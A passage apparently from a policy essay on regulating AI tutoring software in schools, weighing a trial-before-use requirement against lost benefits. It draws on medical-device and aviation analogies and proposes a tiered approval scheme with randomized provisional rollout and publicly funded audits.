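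The lost-benefits argument depends on what share of products work. Suppose that a good tutor raises the pass rate by 5 points in each year of use, a bad one lowers it by 5, and a trial takes one year and always gives the right answer. Over three years, a school that buys immediately gains 15 points from a good tutor and loses 15 from a bad one. A school that waits for the trial gains 10 points if the tutor is good and loses nothing if it is bad. Waiting is better unless more than 75% of products work. But if the school that buys immediately tests its own pupils and drops a bad tutor after a year, it loses only 5 points, and waiting is better only if fewer than half of products work.

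Nobody knows the real share, and the possible gains and harms won't be equal. But the calculation shows that requiring proof before use is most valuable where schools are bad at noticing failure or slow to act on it. Casap's argument has the same gap as the arguments it criticises, because children lose a benefit during a ban only if the software works, and showing that it works takes evidence.

### How far the analogies hold

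Unlike most medicines, a language model may change after approval. This weakens the comparison only somewhat, because medical regulators have already had to deal with AI that changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. A tutoring company could submit a similar plan for changes to its language model or mastery threshold.

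Medicine doesn't require a trial for everything. Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, reach the US market without prior review. Schools also often change textbooks and teaching methods without a trial, even though these can teach badly too. The comparison with medicine therefore supports requiring strict proof for software with serious or lasting effects, but much less for a quiz app.

The Council of Europe study's reply to the claim that regulation stops innovation is weaker. It points out that the pharmaceutical industry is both heavily regulated and highly innovative, but drug companies can recover the cost of trials through patents and high prices. If a company proved that its way of teaching fractions was effective, competitors would probably copy it within a year, so public money would have to pay for much of the evidence.

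Aircraft crashes are obvious, and investigators publish the causes. When an AI tutor moves a pupil on too early, there is no comparable evidence to investigate unless someone tests the pupil. Schools would need to test samples of pupils and report failures to a national body, as the equivalent of a crash report. Aviation also shows the risk of certification that isn't independent of the manufacturer. US regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

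### A tiered design

A legislature can match the proof it demands to what a product does to learners. The tiers below are one possible version.

| Use | Before schools use it | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Practice that a teacher or pupil can ignore, such as a quiz app | Public declaration by the provider; the regulator checks a sample | Revised declaration |
| A chat with pupils, or control over what they study for months | Independent tests of safety and accuracy, then provisional approval in a limited number of schools while a learning trial runs | Repeat of the stored tests; larger changes follow a plan the regulator has approved |
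| Grades, placement or discipline | Independent audit of error rates by group, and an appeal procedure that works | The output doesn't count until the new version passes |
| Uses with serious risks and no credible benefit, such as reading pupils' emotions for discipline | Ban | Ban |

The maths tutor would start in the second tier and move to the third if its unit score counted towards grades. The tier should depend on the use, since the same technology can be harmless in one use and intrusive in another. The Council of Europe study gives the example of eye tracking, which may be essential for some disabled learners but can also supply data for an intrusive profile.

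Provisional approval answers much of the objection about lost benefits. Suppose 80 schools want the tutor. The ministry picks 40 by lot to start in September, and the other 40 start a year later if the results are good. The delay that opponents object to gives the ministry a comparison group. If pupils in the first group do worse on the paper test than those in the second, the second group does not start.

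A levy on all providers, in proportion to their revenue, could pay for the tests and trials, with some public money for small companies. The regulator would assign the auditors and pay them from this fund, as in Gujarat. It would also publish every result, including failures, so that a district with 400 pupils could use the same evidence as one with 8,000.

Providers would still try to describe their products so that they fit a lower tier, as New York employers did with hiring software. The regulator therefore needs the power to move a product up a tier when schools use it for grading, however the provider describes it. It also needs staff who can run the tests. A ministry without such staff would do better to start with the third tier, where a mistake harms a learner most, than to license hundreds of products by reading their paperwork.
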